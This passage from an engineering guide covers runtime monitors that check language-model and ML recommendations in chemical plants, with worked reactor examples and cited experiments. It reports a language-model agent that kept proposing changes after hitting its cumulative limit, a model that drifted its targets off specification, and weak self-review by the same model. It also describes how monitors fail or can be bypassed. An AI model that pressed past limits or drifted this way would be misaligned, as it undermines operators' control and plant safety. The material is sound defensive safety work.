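*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a similar gap in a real machine that coats mirrors with thin films under the direction of a language model. The control software sends commands from the language model and from human operators through the same interlocks, so the language model can't bypass them. But this safety layer has no model of the coating process, so it can protect the machine but can't tell whether a permitted recipe will produce a good film.

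### Limits on step size and speed

A step limit restricts how far a parameter may move at one time. For an increase, the monitor calculates

new setting = present setting + the smaller of (proposed change, largest permitted step)

Suppose the reactor's feed may rise by at most 0.25 kg/min every five minutes. A recommendation to go from 7.5 to 8.0 kg/min then takes two steps. An engineer choosing the limit has to know how quickly the plant responds and how long the state check or an operator needs to notice a problem.

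In the example reactor, raising the feed by 0.25 kg/min every five minutes is too fast. Each step eventually warms the reactor by 2 °C, but only about 0.2 °C of that appears before the next step. If the ML component keeps recommending increases and no range limit stops them, the temperature takes about 45 minutes to reach 88 °C. By then the feed is 10 kg/min, which is enough to bring the reactor to its interlock at 100 °C.

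A step limit can also block a move towards safety. If the cooling deteriorates and the ML component recommends cutting the feed from 8.5 to 6 kg/min, applying the same limit to reductions would spread the cut over 50 minutes. A looser limit for reductions solves this in the reactor. In other equipment, a reduction may be the dangerous change, such as reducing the gas flow through a compressor that is close to surge.

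The monitor also needs a limit on total change, because small changes can add up to a large one. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) used such a limit on live industrial equipment, where a language-model agent adjusted air temperature and humidity. In one run, the agent reached the cumulative limit and kept proposing further changes, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

### Rules on combinations of parameters

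Two settings can each be safe and still be dangerous together. Suppose the ML component also sets the coolant flow, and recommends a feed of 8.0 kg/min along with less coolant, which lowers the heat removal from 125 to 100. Both values may be within their own ranges, but the reactor would settle at 100 °C. A rule that links them catches this:

1,000 × feed ≤ 68 × heat removal

Here 68 is the permitted 88 °C minus the coolant's 20 °C. The proposal fails because 8,000 is more than 6,800. With the rule in place, the feed's own upper limit can rise above 8.5, because the rule allows more feed when there is more cooling.

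*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) uses a simpler rule of this kind. A distillation column separates a light substance, which leaves at the top, from a heavier one, which leaves at the bottom. A language model proposes how much of the light substance the top and bottom products should each contain, and the rule requires the top figure to be higher.

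Engineers can derive combination rules from heat and material balances, but they have to know which parameters affect each other. They also need reliable values for quantities that the plant doesn't measure directly. For example, if the monitor estimates heat removal from coolant flow, it will miss fouling and approve feed rates that are too high.

Wrong rejections tend to happen when the values in a combined change arrive separately. For example, a feed of 9.0 with a heat removal of 140 is safe and settles at about 84 °C. But if the new feed value arrives first, the monitor compares it with the old heat removal of 125 and rejects it. The monitor should check all the proposed values together, then raise the coolant flow before the feed.

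The safety layer in *Narrow and Deep* rejected 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, 15 of them because they named a setpoint that the agent wasn't allowed to change in that run. Eleven of those 15 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which should be adjusted together with the supply-air setpoint, according to the plant's knowledge base. This restriction therefore kept the agent from making the full recommended change.

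### A model that predicts where the proposal leads

A predictive check starts from the plant's present condition, applies the proposal in a model, and compares the result with the limits. For the example reactor, the monitor can put the proposed feed into the formula for the steady temperature. A feed of 8.0 gives 84 °C and passes, while 10.5 gives 104 °C and fails. The largest feed that keeps the temperature within the 88 °C limit is still 8.5, but the monitor now recalculates it whenever its estimate of the heat removal changes. With a heat removal of 100, the largest feed would be 6.8.

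Larger plants need a simulation that runs forward in time. Rosenthal copies the plant's present state into a simulator and runs each proposal for 30 minutes, as do Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. In some designs, the language model can try again if the result crosses a limit. When the attempts run out, Vyas and Mercangöz hand control to a fallback controller or an operator, and *From Detection to Action* (2026) hands it to the plant's safety system. The published algorithm in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) instead sends the last rejected action to the plant, which defeats the purpose of the check.

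The simulation has to cover a long enough period. In the example reactor, 30 minutes is too short. A feed of 9 kg/min passes because the temperature has only reached 86.3 °C by then, but the temperature crosses the 88 °C limit after 44 minutes. With a 15-minute simulation, even 10.5 kg/min would pass, at 87.5 °C. A two-hour simulation would cover 95 per cent of the temperature change. The monitor can also repeat the simulation every few minutes for the setting in force. Even with a 30-minute simulation, it would then detect that 9 kg/min is too high after about a quarter of an hour.

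One of the checks that Vyas and Mercangöz tested includes a second condition that helps with short horizons. It gives each variable a safety margin:

margin = (limit − predicted value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit where the protection acts. The monitor rejects a proposal that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing, even if the proposal would cross no limit. In the example reactor, with its interlock at 100 °C, a feed of 9 kg/min would reduce the margin from 1 to 0.68 within 30 minutes, so the monitor would reject it. A series of smaller increases could still pass, since the monitor compares each one with the latest state of the plant.

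Looking only at the final temperature causes the opposite error. At a feed of 9.5 kg/min, the reactor would eventually settle at 96 °C, but if the plan is to hold that feed for ten minutes and then return to 7.5 kg/min, the reactor never gets above 83.5 °C. The monitor would block this harmless adjustment unless it simulated the complete plan.

The check is only as accurate as the model. If the true heat removal is 115 instead of 125, an error of 8 per cent, the temperature at a feed of 8.5 kg/min settles at 94 °C instead of 88 °C. An engineer who considers such an error possible should calculate with 115, which lowers the maximum feed to 7.8 kg/min and the maximum production by about 8 per cent.

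### A check that a safe return remains possible

A proposal can keep the plant within its limits for now but lead to a state where a later violation is unavoidable. The strongest checks therefore require that, after the proposed move, at least one workable plan still leads back to safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* uses the term "safety filter" for a process that monitors proposed actions and changes them where necessary to avoid such states.

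Suppose the monitor runs every five minutes and the ML component recommends 10.5 kg/min. After five minutes at that rate, the reactor is at 82.8 °C. If the feed valve can close at once, the temperature is easy to bring back down, because the reactor starts to cool as soon as the feed stops. The monitor could even accept 10.5 kg/min for one interval, as long as it is certain to run again and cut the feed in time.

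Suppose the equipment upstream allows the feed to fall by only 0.05 kg/min each minute. If the reduction starts after the same five minutes, the reactor keeps warming and peaks at 90.5 °C, about 39 minutes after the jump. The monitor therefore has to reject the proposed 10.5 now, even though the temperature would still be acceptable in five minutes.

For this check, engineers must know how fast each correction can take effect and whether it will work. The monitor will wrongly approve a proposal if its plan relies on closing a valve that is stuck. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, an interlock can signal a vent to open fully while a fault holds it at 20 per cent open. In four of their fault scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling in the condenser, none of the single actions they evaluated could recover the plant.

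The check can also be too strict if the monitor considers only one way back. In the example, cutting the feed slowly isn't enough after a jump to 10.5, but cutting it slowly while increasing the coolant flow might be.

### The smallest safe correction

Instead of rejecting an unsafe recommendation, the monitor can replace it with the closest safe one. *FAITH* (2026), a study of safety filters for reinforcement learning, gives the usual formula. With u for the settings the monitor sends to the plant, u_ML for those the ML component recommends and x for the plant's present state, the monitor solves

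minimise ‖u − u_ML‖² subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0

The double bars stand for distance, and g is a function that is positive when a setting is unsafe. If the recommendation is safe, the distance is zero and nothing changes. If the feed is the only adjustable setting and its limit is 8.5, the formula changes 10.5 to 8.5 and leaves 8.0 unchanged.

With two parameters, the closest safe pair depends on how the designer measures distance. The unsafe pair from before had a feed of 8.0 kg/min and a heat removal of 100. If the monitor measures each change as a share of the normal value (7.5 for feed and 125 for heat removal), the closest safe pair is a feed of about 7.5 with a heat removal of about 110. If it uses the raw numbers, one unit of heat removal counts as much as one kg/min of feed, so nearly all of the correction is to the feed, which drops to 6.8. Both pairs put the reactor at 88 °C, but the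 second reduces production much more.

*FAITH* lists further weaknesses. The closest safe action isn't necessarily the best one for the task, and finding it can take a lot of computation when a learned function defines safety. The formula also has no answer when no setting is safe. If the coolant stops while the reactor is at 95 °C, even a feed of zero leaves it at 95 °C, so the monitor needs a separate rule for such cases.

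The safety constraint g in the formula must be supplied separately. Control barrier functions and predictive safety filters are two systematic ways to do this.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures the distance to the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. According to the definition in *DiffCVaR* (2026), every permitted setting must satisfy a condition on how fast h changes. In its simplest form, the condition is

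dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

The plant may approach the edge of the safe region, but the remaining distance, h, can shrink by at most a fraction γ per minute. The permitted speed of approach therefore falls to zero as h does, so a plant that starts inside the safe region stays there.

For the reactor, h = 88 − T. The reactor warms at 0.2 × feed − 0.025 × (T − 20) °C per minute, so the condition becomes a limit on the feed:

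feed ≤ 0.125 × (T − 20) + 5γ × (88 − T)

The designer chooses γ, which determines how boldly the reactor may approach 88 °C.

| Temperature | Highest feed, γ = 0.025 | Highest feed, γ = 0.05 | Highest feed, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 8.5 kg/min | 9.5 kg/min | 11.5 kg/min |
| 84 °C | 8.5 kg/min | 9.0 kg/min | 10.0 kg/min |
| 88 °C | 8.5 kg/min | 8.5 kg/min | 8.5 kg/min |

At the lowest γ, the barrier function is the same as the fixed cap. With γ at 0.1, it leaves the recommended 10.5 unchanged at first, starts to reduce it when the reactor reaches 82.7 °C, and lowers it to 8.5 as the temperature nears 88 °C.

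The guarantee holds only if the model is exact, the monitor knows the true state, and at every point in the safe region some available setting satisfies the condition. The last assumption can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if the feed must not fall below 5 kg/min and the heat removal drops to 60, the reactor is still warming at 88 °C whatever the monitor does.

Model error does less damage here than with a fixed cap, because the monitor keeps measuring the actual temperature. If the true heat removal is again 115 instead of 125, the barrier function with γ = 0.1 reduces the feed further once the temperature passes 88 °C, and the reactor settles at 89.4 °C instead of 94 °C. To keep it below 88 °C, the designer can subtract the largest unexpected warming rate, here 0.14 °C per minute, from the permitted rate. The highest feed at 88 °C then falls to 7.8, the same as for a cap based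 on 115. The designer can cover disturbances such as warmer coolant in the same way, if it is known how large they might get.

The condition as written must also hold at every instant, and a monitor that runs every five minutes can't ensure that. With γ at 0.3, the monitor would allow a feed of 19.5 kg/min at 80 °C, and the reactor would be at 91 °C before the next check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to versions of the condition for sampled time, which limit how much of the distance a plant may use up between checks.

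### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter looks for a complete plan instead of a single safe setting. At each check it

1. takes the present state and the recommended setting,
2. searches for a series of settings that keeps the plant within its limits over the whole horizon, with a first setting as close as possible to the recommendation,
3. sends only that first setting to the plant, and
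4. repeats the search at the next check.

A well-designed filter also requires the plan to end with the plant in a state that a simple, known control can hold safely for as long as necessary. In the reactor, this could be a temperature of at most 88 °C with a feed of at most 8.5 kg/min. This removes the problem of the short horizon, because a plan that still had the feed at 9 kg/min after 30 minutes would be rejected.

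If the feed can fall by only 0.05 kg/min each minute, the filter reduces the recommended feed from 10.5 to just under 10 kg/min. That is the highest feed it can allow for five minutes and still keep the reactor below 88 °C afterwards. At the next check, it must start reducing the feed, whatever the ML component recommends.

If the filter found a complete plan at one check, the rest of that plan is still available at the next, so the filter always has a safe option. This guarantee holds only if the plant behaves as the model predicts. After an unexpected disturbance, the old plan may no longer work and there may be no new one.

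Designers can leave room for this by tightening the limits. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), which applies a predictive filter to continuous antibody production, adds a margin θ to every constraint:

g(x, u) + θ ≤ 0

The method searches for a compromise between a margin so small that it allows violations and one so large that it wastes production. It assumes, without proof, that the plant stays stable when the filter keeps changing the controller's settings.

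The guarantee can also be limited to the planning horizon. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) adds filters to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and claims a guarantee for them only within that horizon. Without a filter, the controller strayed up to 1.9 metres from its planned path.

A predictive filter is probably the hardest of these methods to assess in the conventional way the Japanese definition requires, because it needs a plant model and a numerical search that must always find an answer in time. One practical arrangement would be to let the filter make fine corrections, then check its output against a fixed range that an assessor can vouch for.

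### Experiments with checked proposals

Vyas and Mercangöz compared several checks on the same simulated plant, a reactor and distillation column with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. In 20 scenarios, one or more faults occurred, such as a failed pump or a leak, and a language model proposed up to three commands at a time to keep the plant running. The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano when it could make a new decision every five minutes.

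| Check on the proposals | Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Saving compared with no language model |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 18 | – |
| No check beyond valid commands and ranges | 9 | $179,000 |
| Second call to the same language model | 11 | $135,000 |
| 30-minute simulation | 5 | $260,000 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | $259,000 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | $237,000 |

The fixed rules did as well as the simulation, although they don't predict physical effects. They check, for example, that the proposal cites real measurements from the plant's records and that the plant's current operating mode permits the action. The simulation was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its hidden faults, so it would do worse on a real plant.

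Results were worse when the language model reviewed its own proposals. It approved some actions that led to a plant stop and rejected others that might have helped. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without a check, 15 with the language-model review and 7 with fixed rules.

The experiment ran each combination only once, so the difference between five stops and six means little. A stop here usually means that an interlock acted, not that an accident happened. The savings depend mostly on an assumed cost of $20,000 per stop. The simulated plant also paused while the language model and the check ran, whereas in a real plant a fault would keep developing.

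Rosenthal, an independent researcher, ran ten repetitions per case on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for the two products, and the monitor tested each 30-minute simulation against nine limits. If a proposal failed, the monitor kept the last accepted targets.

At one difficult operating point, the feed rose by 20 per cent. In six of ten runs without the monitor, the language model stopped holding the plant to the specification and kept resetting its targets to match wherever the plant had drifted. In one of these runs, the light substance reached 69 per cent of the bottom product, against a specification of 1 per cent. The monitor stopped the drift just inside its 3 per cent limit. With the monitor, the median error, measured as the deviation from specification added up over time, fell from 6.4 to 0.49.

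The monitor didn't prevent the early drift. Each early proposal looked safe on its own because the simulation didn't include later proposals. By the time the monitor intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted. The monitor then rejected the language model's attempt to return to specification because the simulation predicted a physically impossible negative flow. A one-line change to the language model's instructions eliminated the drift.

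The monitor wrongly rejected proposals because its upper limit for the top product's purity, 99 per cent, was also the specification. Even the slightest overshoot counted as a violation, which accounted for 534 of the monitor's 590 interventions. In 221 interventions, the monitor blocked the specified value and replaced it with the same value. At another operating point, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and none of the runs could continue because there was no earlier target to fall back on. In the example reactor, running at exactly 88 °C with a limit of 88 °C would have the same effect.

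Despite all these interventions, the median control error under normal operating conditions was the same or lower with the monitor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a filter doesn't reduce the performance that reinforcement learning can eventually reach, as long as the filter is permissive enough. A limit set exactly at the specification doesn't meet that condition.

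## What should happen when the monitor rejects a recommendation?

After a rejection, the plant still needs a setting for the next few minutes. The monitor can clip the recommended value to the nearest permitted one, hold the last accepted setting, hand control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers already trust, ask the operator, or call for a shutdown. Any of these can be wrong, depending on what the equipment is doing.

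### Clipping and holding

Clipping suits a recommendation that goes slightly too far in a sensible direction. It is risky when the ML component changes several parameters together. Suppose it recommends cutting the example reactor's feed from 7.5 to 5.5 kg/min and its heat removal from 125 to 90, to save coolant. With both changes, the reactor would settle at about 81 °C. If a step limit clips the feed cut to 0.25 kg/min but allows the full cut in heat removal, the reactor would heat up toward about 101 °C, above its interlock limit. The monitor should therefore check the whole set of values again after clipping any of them.

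Holding the last accepted setting is safe only while the conditions under which it was accepted still apply. For example, a feed of 8.0 kg/min gives a temperature of 84 °C with coolant at 20 °C, but 94 °C if the coolant warms to 30 °C. A held setting therefore needs the same repeated checks as a new one, and a time limit after which the fallback controller takes over.

Holding can be dangerous partway through a start-up, even when nothing else changes. Suppose feed enters at 5 kg/min while the vessel is still so cool that only half the feed reacts. If the monitor rejects the next heating step and holds for 30 minutes, 75 kg of unreacted feed builds up, enough to warm the contents by 15 °C if it later reacts all at once. Engineers need to decide beforehand at which points in a start-up the plant can hold safely, and whether to go back or forward from the other points.

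### Why stopping can be dangerous

Some processes keep producing heat after their feeds stop, which can lead to an explosion, as it did at a reactor in Japan in 2012. That accident did not involve machine learning. According to Mitsui Chemicals (2013), the reactor made an organic peroxide by blowing air through a liquid at 96 °C, and the air also stirred the liquid. When the site's steam supply failed, operators started an emergency shutdown. The interlock replaced the air with nitrogen, which stopped the oxidation but kept the liquid moving, and switched the cooling coils to emergency water.

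The peroxide was still decomposing. In *Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended*, Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health measured self-heating from 95 °C upwards, so the peroxide could heat itself at the reactor's normal temperature. About an hour into the shutdown, an operator thought the cooling was too slow and released the interlock to go back to the usual cooling water. This also cut off the nitrogen. The cooling coils reached only the lower part of the liquid, so without stirring the upper part heated up. The reactor burst 95 minutes later, at an estimated ten times its design pressure or more. One person died and 25 were injured.

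The definition of "stop" therefore has to specify which flows end, which continue, and under what conditions the continuing flows may also end. Mitsui Chemicals changed its system so that releasing the interlock no longer stops the nitrogen. Operators may now release the interlock only at 80 °C or below and with at most 1 per cent oxygen, after the chief has confirmed both.

A monitor that cuts off an ML component has to leave another controller running any cooling or stirring the component was setting. If the plant has to shut down, the independent safety system should carry out the shutdown sequence.

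### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a systematic way of switching to a fallback controller. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It is still in use: Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make it the runtime safety layer of their proposed design. It combines a complex controller, here the ML component, with a trusted one and a monitor that chooses between them:

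1. The complex controller proposes a setting.
2. The monitor predicts the plant's state at the next check if that setting takes effect.
3. The monitor tests whether the predicted state is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can bring the plant back without crossing a limit.
4. If it is, the setting takes effect. If not, the trusted controller takes over at once, from a state that the previous check found to be recoverable.
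5. The trusted controller stays in charge until the plant is well inside the region.

Suppose the example reactor's fallback controller lowers the feed to 7.5 kg/min, again by at most 0.05 kg/min each minute. The recoverable region for the 88 °C limit then looks like this:

| Temperature now | Highest feed from which the fallback controller can still stay within 88 °C |
|---|---|
| 80 °C | 10.2 kg/min |
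| 84 °C | 9.7 kg/min |
| 86 °C | 9.4 kg/min |
| 88 °C | 8.5 kg/min |

The table also shows why step 2 is necessary. At 80 °C, a feed of 10.1 kg/min is inside the region, but after five minutes at that feed the reactor is outside it, and the temperature peaks at 88.6 °C even if the fallback controller takes over.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two working versions. In one, a small neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index,

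xᵀPx

where x contains the two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix worked out beforehand. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. When a push drove the index too high, a conventional controller took over and steadied the pendulum, and the network resumed once the index had fallen below 0.1.

The team left out the prediction step because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious. Leaving it out never caused a failure in their experiments, but they advise designers to allow for the possibility that it could.

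The other version was a small rover driving along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. In the zone closest to the obstacle, the monitor stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent the stop command within 100 milliseconds. When a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, the caps slowed the rover and it still finished the course. These demonstrations don't establish how often such a system would fail.

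### What carries over to a plant

The same switching logic can be used in a plant, and because a plant changes slowly, its monitor has minutes to make the prediction that Nesti and colleagues left out. Their pendulum's control loop took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Their monitor also checked that the network's output was arriving on time, and a plant monitor should likewise treat a missing or outdated recommendation as a rejection. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to report openly when their output is unknown or degraded, and the monitor could also treat such a report as a rejection.

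The recoverable region is much harder to establish for a plant than for a pendulum. Four numbers describe the pendulum's state, but a plant's state includes fouling and unreacted material that nobody measures directly. With the fouled cooler from earlier, even the fallback feed of 7.5 kg/min is too high, so no starting point is recoverable and the table above no longer applies. Engineers also can't test the region by pushing a real reactor to its edge, as they can with a pendulum.

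A plant's fallback controller may depend on other units and on shared utilities, unlike the rover, which could wait safely wherever it stopped. If an upstream unit makes 10 kg/min and the unit under fallback control takes only 7.5 kg/min, a tank between them with room for 300 kg fills in two hours. At Mitsui Chemicals, the emergency cooling needed more water pressure, and someone had to ask the utilities plant to raise it. A recoverable region for a plant should therefore include the state of its tanks and utilities.

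One fallback controller may not suit every situation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, gave a wheeled robot several fallback controllers. For paths of different curvature, they calculated beforehand the region of states from which each controller could recover. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the regions that apply to the path ahead, so it avoids switching too early because of bends the path doesn't have. The decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds. A refinery could similarly store a region for each crude oil, though it would have to calculate far larger regions.

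### Switching back and smooth transfer

If the monitor returns control to the ML component too readily, the two controllers alternate. Suppose the ML component keeps recommending a feed rate of 10.5 kg/min, the fallback controller uses 7.5, and the feed rate can change at once. The monitor switches to the fallback controller at 88 °C. If it returns control at 87 °C, the cycle repeats every 8 minutes, or about 185 times a day. If it returns control at 82 °C, the cycle repeats every 68 minutes, or about 21 times a day. If it is set to return control at 80 °C, it never does, because the reactor approaches that temperature without reaching it.

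A wider gap slows the cycle but doesn't end it, so the monitor should also require the ML component's current recommendation to pass the proposal check before returning control to it. After several switches in one shift, the monitor could lock the component out until a person has investigated the cause. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the trusted controller passes information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. In a plant, the monitor could send the current limit back so the ML component can search for a setting within it.

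When another controller takes over, the valves should not move abruptly. The new controller can start from the current setting and move gradually to its own, which engineers call bumpless transfer. If the plant is close to a limit, though, correcting quickly matters more than avoiding a sudden change. The ML component also needs to receive the current setting, or it will calculate its next recommendation from one that was never applied.

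Another approach is to blend the two outputs:

setting = (1 − σ) × recommendation + σ × fallback setting

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches its limit. If σ rises evenly between 80 and 88 °C, the example reactor settles at 86 °C with a feed of 8.25 kg/min, although one controller was driving it toward 104 °C and the other toward 80 °C. That is harmless here, but Jäger and colleagues warn that blending can create unintended resting points like this one, or make two sensible corrections cancel out, so it is hard to prove safe. A clean switch is the better choice for a monitor that assessors must approve by conventional methods.

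### Three degrees of human involvement

Who acts after a rejection depends on how the plant uses the recommendations. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes distinguishes three arrangements:

- **The output takes effect directly.** Nobody is waiting to decide, so the clip, hold or switch has to be automatic.
- **A person confirms the output.** The ML component makes a decision, and a person always verifies it before it takes effect. After a rejection, the plant needs a safe setting while that person thinks.
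- **The output is supplementary information.** The person makes the decision, using the output as one source among others. The monitor withholds the rejected value.

The guidelines use an AI safety level (AISL) to grade how well the ML component must avoid harmful misjudgements. They set a lower AISL for some uses in which a person decides, so it matters whether that person really checks the recommendation.

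Time is the most obvious constraint. Spending two minutes carefully checking each of 288 daily recommendations would take 9.6 hours. If one recommendation in 300 is dangerous, the operator approves about 299 sound ones for each dangerous one. Some faults, such as a complete loss of coolant, also develop too fast for an operator to correct.

Good advice can also weaken the operator's understanding of the plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, had 48 volunteers, mostly students, handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some irrelevant. About half had an AI system that diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. In two of the three scenarios, it cut the average reaction time by 61 and 76 per cent. But these participants did worse when researchers questioned them about the plant during the task, although their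 ratings of their own awareness did not clearly differ from the other group's. People who lose track of a plant may therefore not realise it. The study did not measure how often participants caught wrong recommendations, which is the purpose of asking operators to confirm them.

Even with enough time, an operator can misread the evidence. At Mitsui Chemicals, a high-temperature alarm for the upper liquid sounded about 40 minutes before the explosion. The operator thought the alarm was for the gas above the liquid and believed the reactor was within its normal range.

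The case for keeping a person involved is that no set of rules covers everything. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) argues that technology can't completely replace human awareness, and notes that IEC 61511 requires engineers to consider the operator's role when designing and validating safety systems. The Mitsui accident also supports this. Early in the shutdown, the automatic cooling wasn't lowering the temperature. The operator checked on site, found the emergency water pressure too low and had it raised. The reactor began to cool within minutes, though the same operator later released the interlock.

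Operators should be free to reject a recommendation that the monitor accepts, because they may know something it doesn't measure. Accepting one that the monitor has rejected should be much harder, requiring written conditions and a second person's approval. Overriding protections is a problem at more than one company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) lists interlock disabling, alarm management and alarm response among the safety issues in a 2018 accident in Texas.

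Having the operator routinely confirm every recommendation is a weak safeguard. Asking for a decision only when the rules and the ML component disagree is more useful, and the Liaison Council gives this arrangement as an example. If they disagreed on 5 per cent of recommendations, the operator would have about 14 decisions a day and could spend time on each.

### What to show and what to log

The operator needs to know which limit the recommendation failed, which setting is in force now, how long it can stay in force, and what has to keep running. The operator also needs to see trends as much as current values. The main screen at Mitsui Chemicals showed temperatures only as numbers, which made the rate of cooling hard to judge, and it didn't show the nitrogen flow at all. No alarm signalled that the stirring gas had stopped.

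When the monitor rejects a recommendation, showing the operator the permitted range is more helpful than showing nothing. The system that Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested displayed a learned value only if it was inside the range recommended by a more transparent model, and otherwise displayed the range. They also suggest a "What If" display of an action's likely consequences, but warn against showing too much at once. Repeated rejections for the same reason should produce one message with a count, so that a badly set limit doesn't flood the alarm list.

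The log should record the original recommendation and the setting that reached the plant, along with the time, the measurements used, the rule and threshold that applied, and the software versions. It should also record the operator's decision, the reason for any override, and what the plant did afterwards. Without the original recommendation, engineers can't count unnecessary interventions or tell whether the ML component is getting worse while the monitor keeps correcting it.

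## What can make the monitor fail together with the ML component?

Suppose 1 recommendation in 100 is dangerous and the monitor misses 1 dangerous case in 10. Then 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and gets through. If the monitor instead misses half of the dangerous recommendations that this particular ML component produces, 5 in 1,000 get through. In a plant that takes 288 recommendations a day, that raises the number of dangerous recommendations that get through from about two a week to about ten.

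The relevant figure is the conditional miss rate, which is the share of this ML component's dangerous recommendations that the monitor misses. It depends on which errors the component makes. Suppose a monitor with only a proposal check misses 2 per cent of recommendations for far too much feed, but 82 per cent of those that look normal and are dangerous only because the cooler has fouled. If an ML component makes 90 feed errors and 10 fouling errors, the monitor misses 10 of the 100 errors. If another component makes 40 feed errors and 60 fouling errors, the same monitor misses 50.

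Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, call an arrangement asymmetric when one part does the work and another detects its errors. They note that such designs are less controversial than running several versions of a program side by side. However, the chance that both parts fail together is no easier to calculate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it simplistic to multiply the two failure rates. Multiplying would imply that two protections that each fail on one demand in 10,000 fail together on only one in 100 million, which no feasible amount of testing could confirm. They also see no strong reasons to believe that figure, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They accept that engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and can find signs that it is missing.

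### What independence requires

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables two protections that engineers had counted as separate. For example, a power cut might stop both the ML component and the monitor. In a cascading failure, one part causes another to fail, as when the ML component fills a shared computer's memory and the monitor stops running.

IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between an ML component and its monitor, according to Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. They propose searching for common-cause and cascading failures with a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, of the whole system. Engineers list the parts, ask how each could fail, and trace what would happen to the rest. Any failure that affects both the recommendation and the monitor needs a change to the design. For the example reactor,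 part of the analysis might look like this:

| What they share | Failure | Effect on the recommendation | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Reads 6 °C low | Too much feed | State check acts 6 °C late |
| Process model | Assumes a clean cooler | Too much feed | Proposal check approves it |
| Computer | Runs out of memory | Last value stays in force | Checks stop |
| Network | Delivers old readings | Based on a past state | Checks a past state |
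| Hazard study | Overlooks a danger | No penalty for it in training | No rule against it |
| Maintenance contractor | Misunderstands a device | Faulty input data | Monitor left disabled |
| Engineering password | Attacker obtains it | Dangerous value | Threshold raised |

An FMEA normally starts from the known ways a part can fail, but these are missing for machine learning. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical ML systems, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. Four said they could not see the model's internal states, sometimes because the supplier kept them secret. The cautious solution is to assume that the ML component can send any value at any time, or none at all, and to check that the monitor still works correctly.

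For random hardware faults, engineers often use a beta factor, the share of failures that affect both devices at once. Suppose each of two thermometers is faulty 1 per cent of the time. If their faults were independent, both would be faulty 0.01 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the faults affect both, both are faulty about 0.06 per cent of the time, six times as often. No comparable factor exists for an ML component's errors, which are not random hardware faults and change with every retraining.

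The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes limits the Japanese guidelines to misjudgements by the ML component. A plant that follows them still has to deal separately with hardware failures, other software, operating procedures and cybersecurity, or most of the table will go unexamined.

### A shared thermometer

If the ML component and the monitor share the thermometer that reads 6 °C low, the ML component treats the reactor as cooler than it is and recommends more feed. The monitor's state check, which is set to act at 88 °C, does not act until the reactor reaches 94 °C.

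The proposal check may fail as well. A fixed cap of 8.5 kg/min doesn't use the thermometer, so it would still keep the clean reactor at 88 °C. But a check that keeps re-estimating the heat removal from the measured temperature would overestimate the cooling because the reading is low, and would permit 9.25 kg/min, at which the reactor settles at 94 °C. If the operator's alarm uses the same thermometer, it won't sound until the reactor reaches 96 °C. The interlock still acts at 100 °C if it has its own thermometer.

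Giving the monitor a second thermometer solves this only if the two are unlikely to fail together. If they sit in the same pocket in the vessel wall, or a technician calibrates both against the same faulty instrument, both may read 6 °C low. Thermometers of different types in different places are safer. The monitor can also raise an alarm when their readings differ by more than, say, 3 °C, and use the higher reading until someone finds the fault.

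Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in self-driving cars. In some designs, the safety system checks planned movements against the main system's own picture of the road. If that picture is missing a pedestrian, the check can't protect them. They suggest giving the safety system separate sensors or separate perception software, although it is difficult to keep two pictures without causing false alarms.

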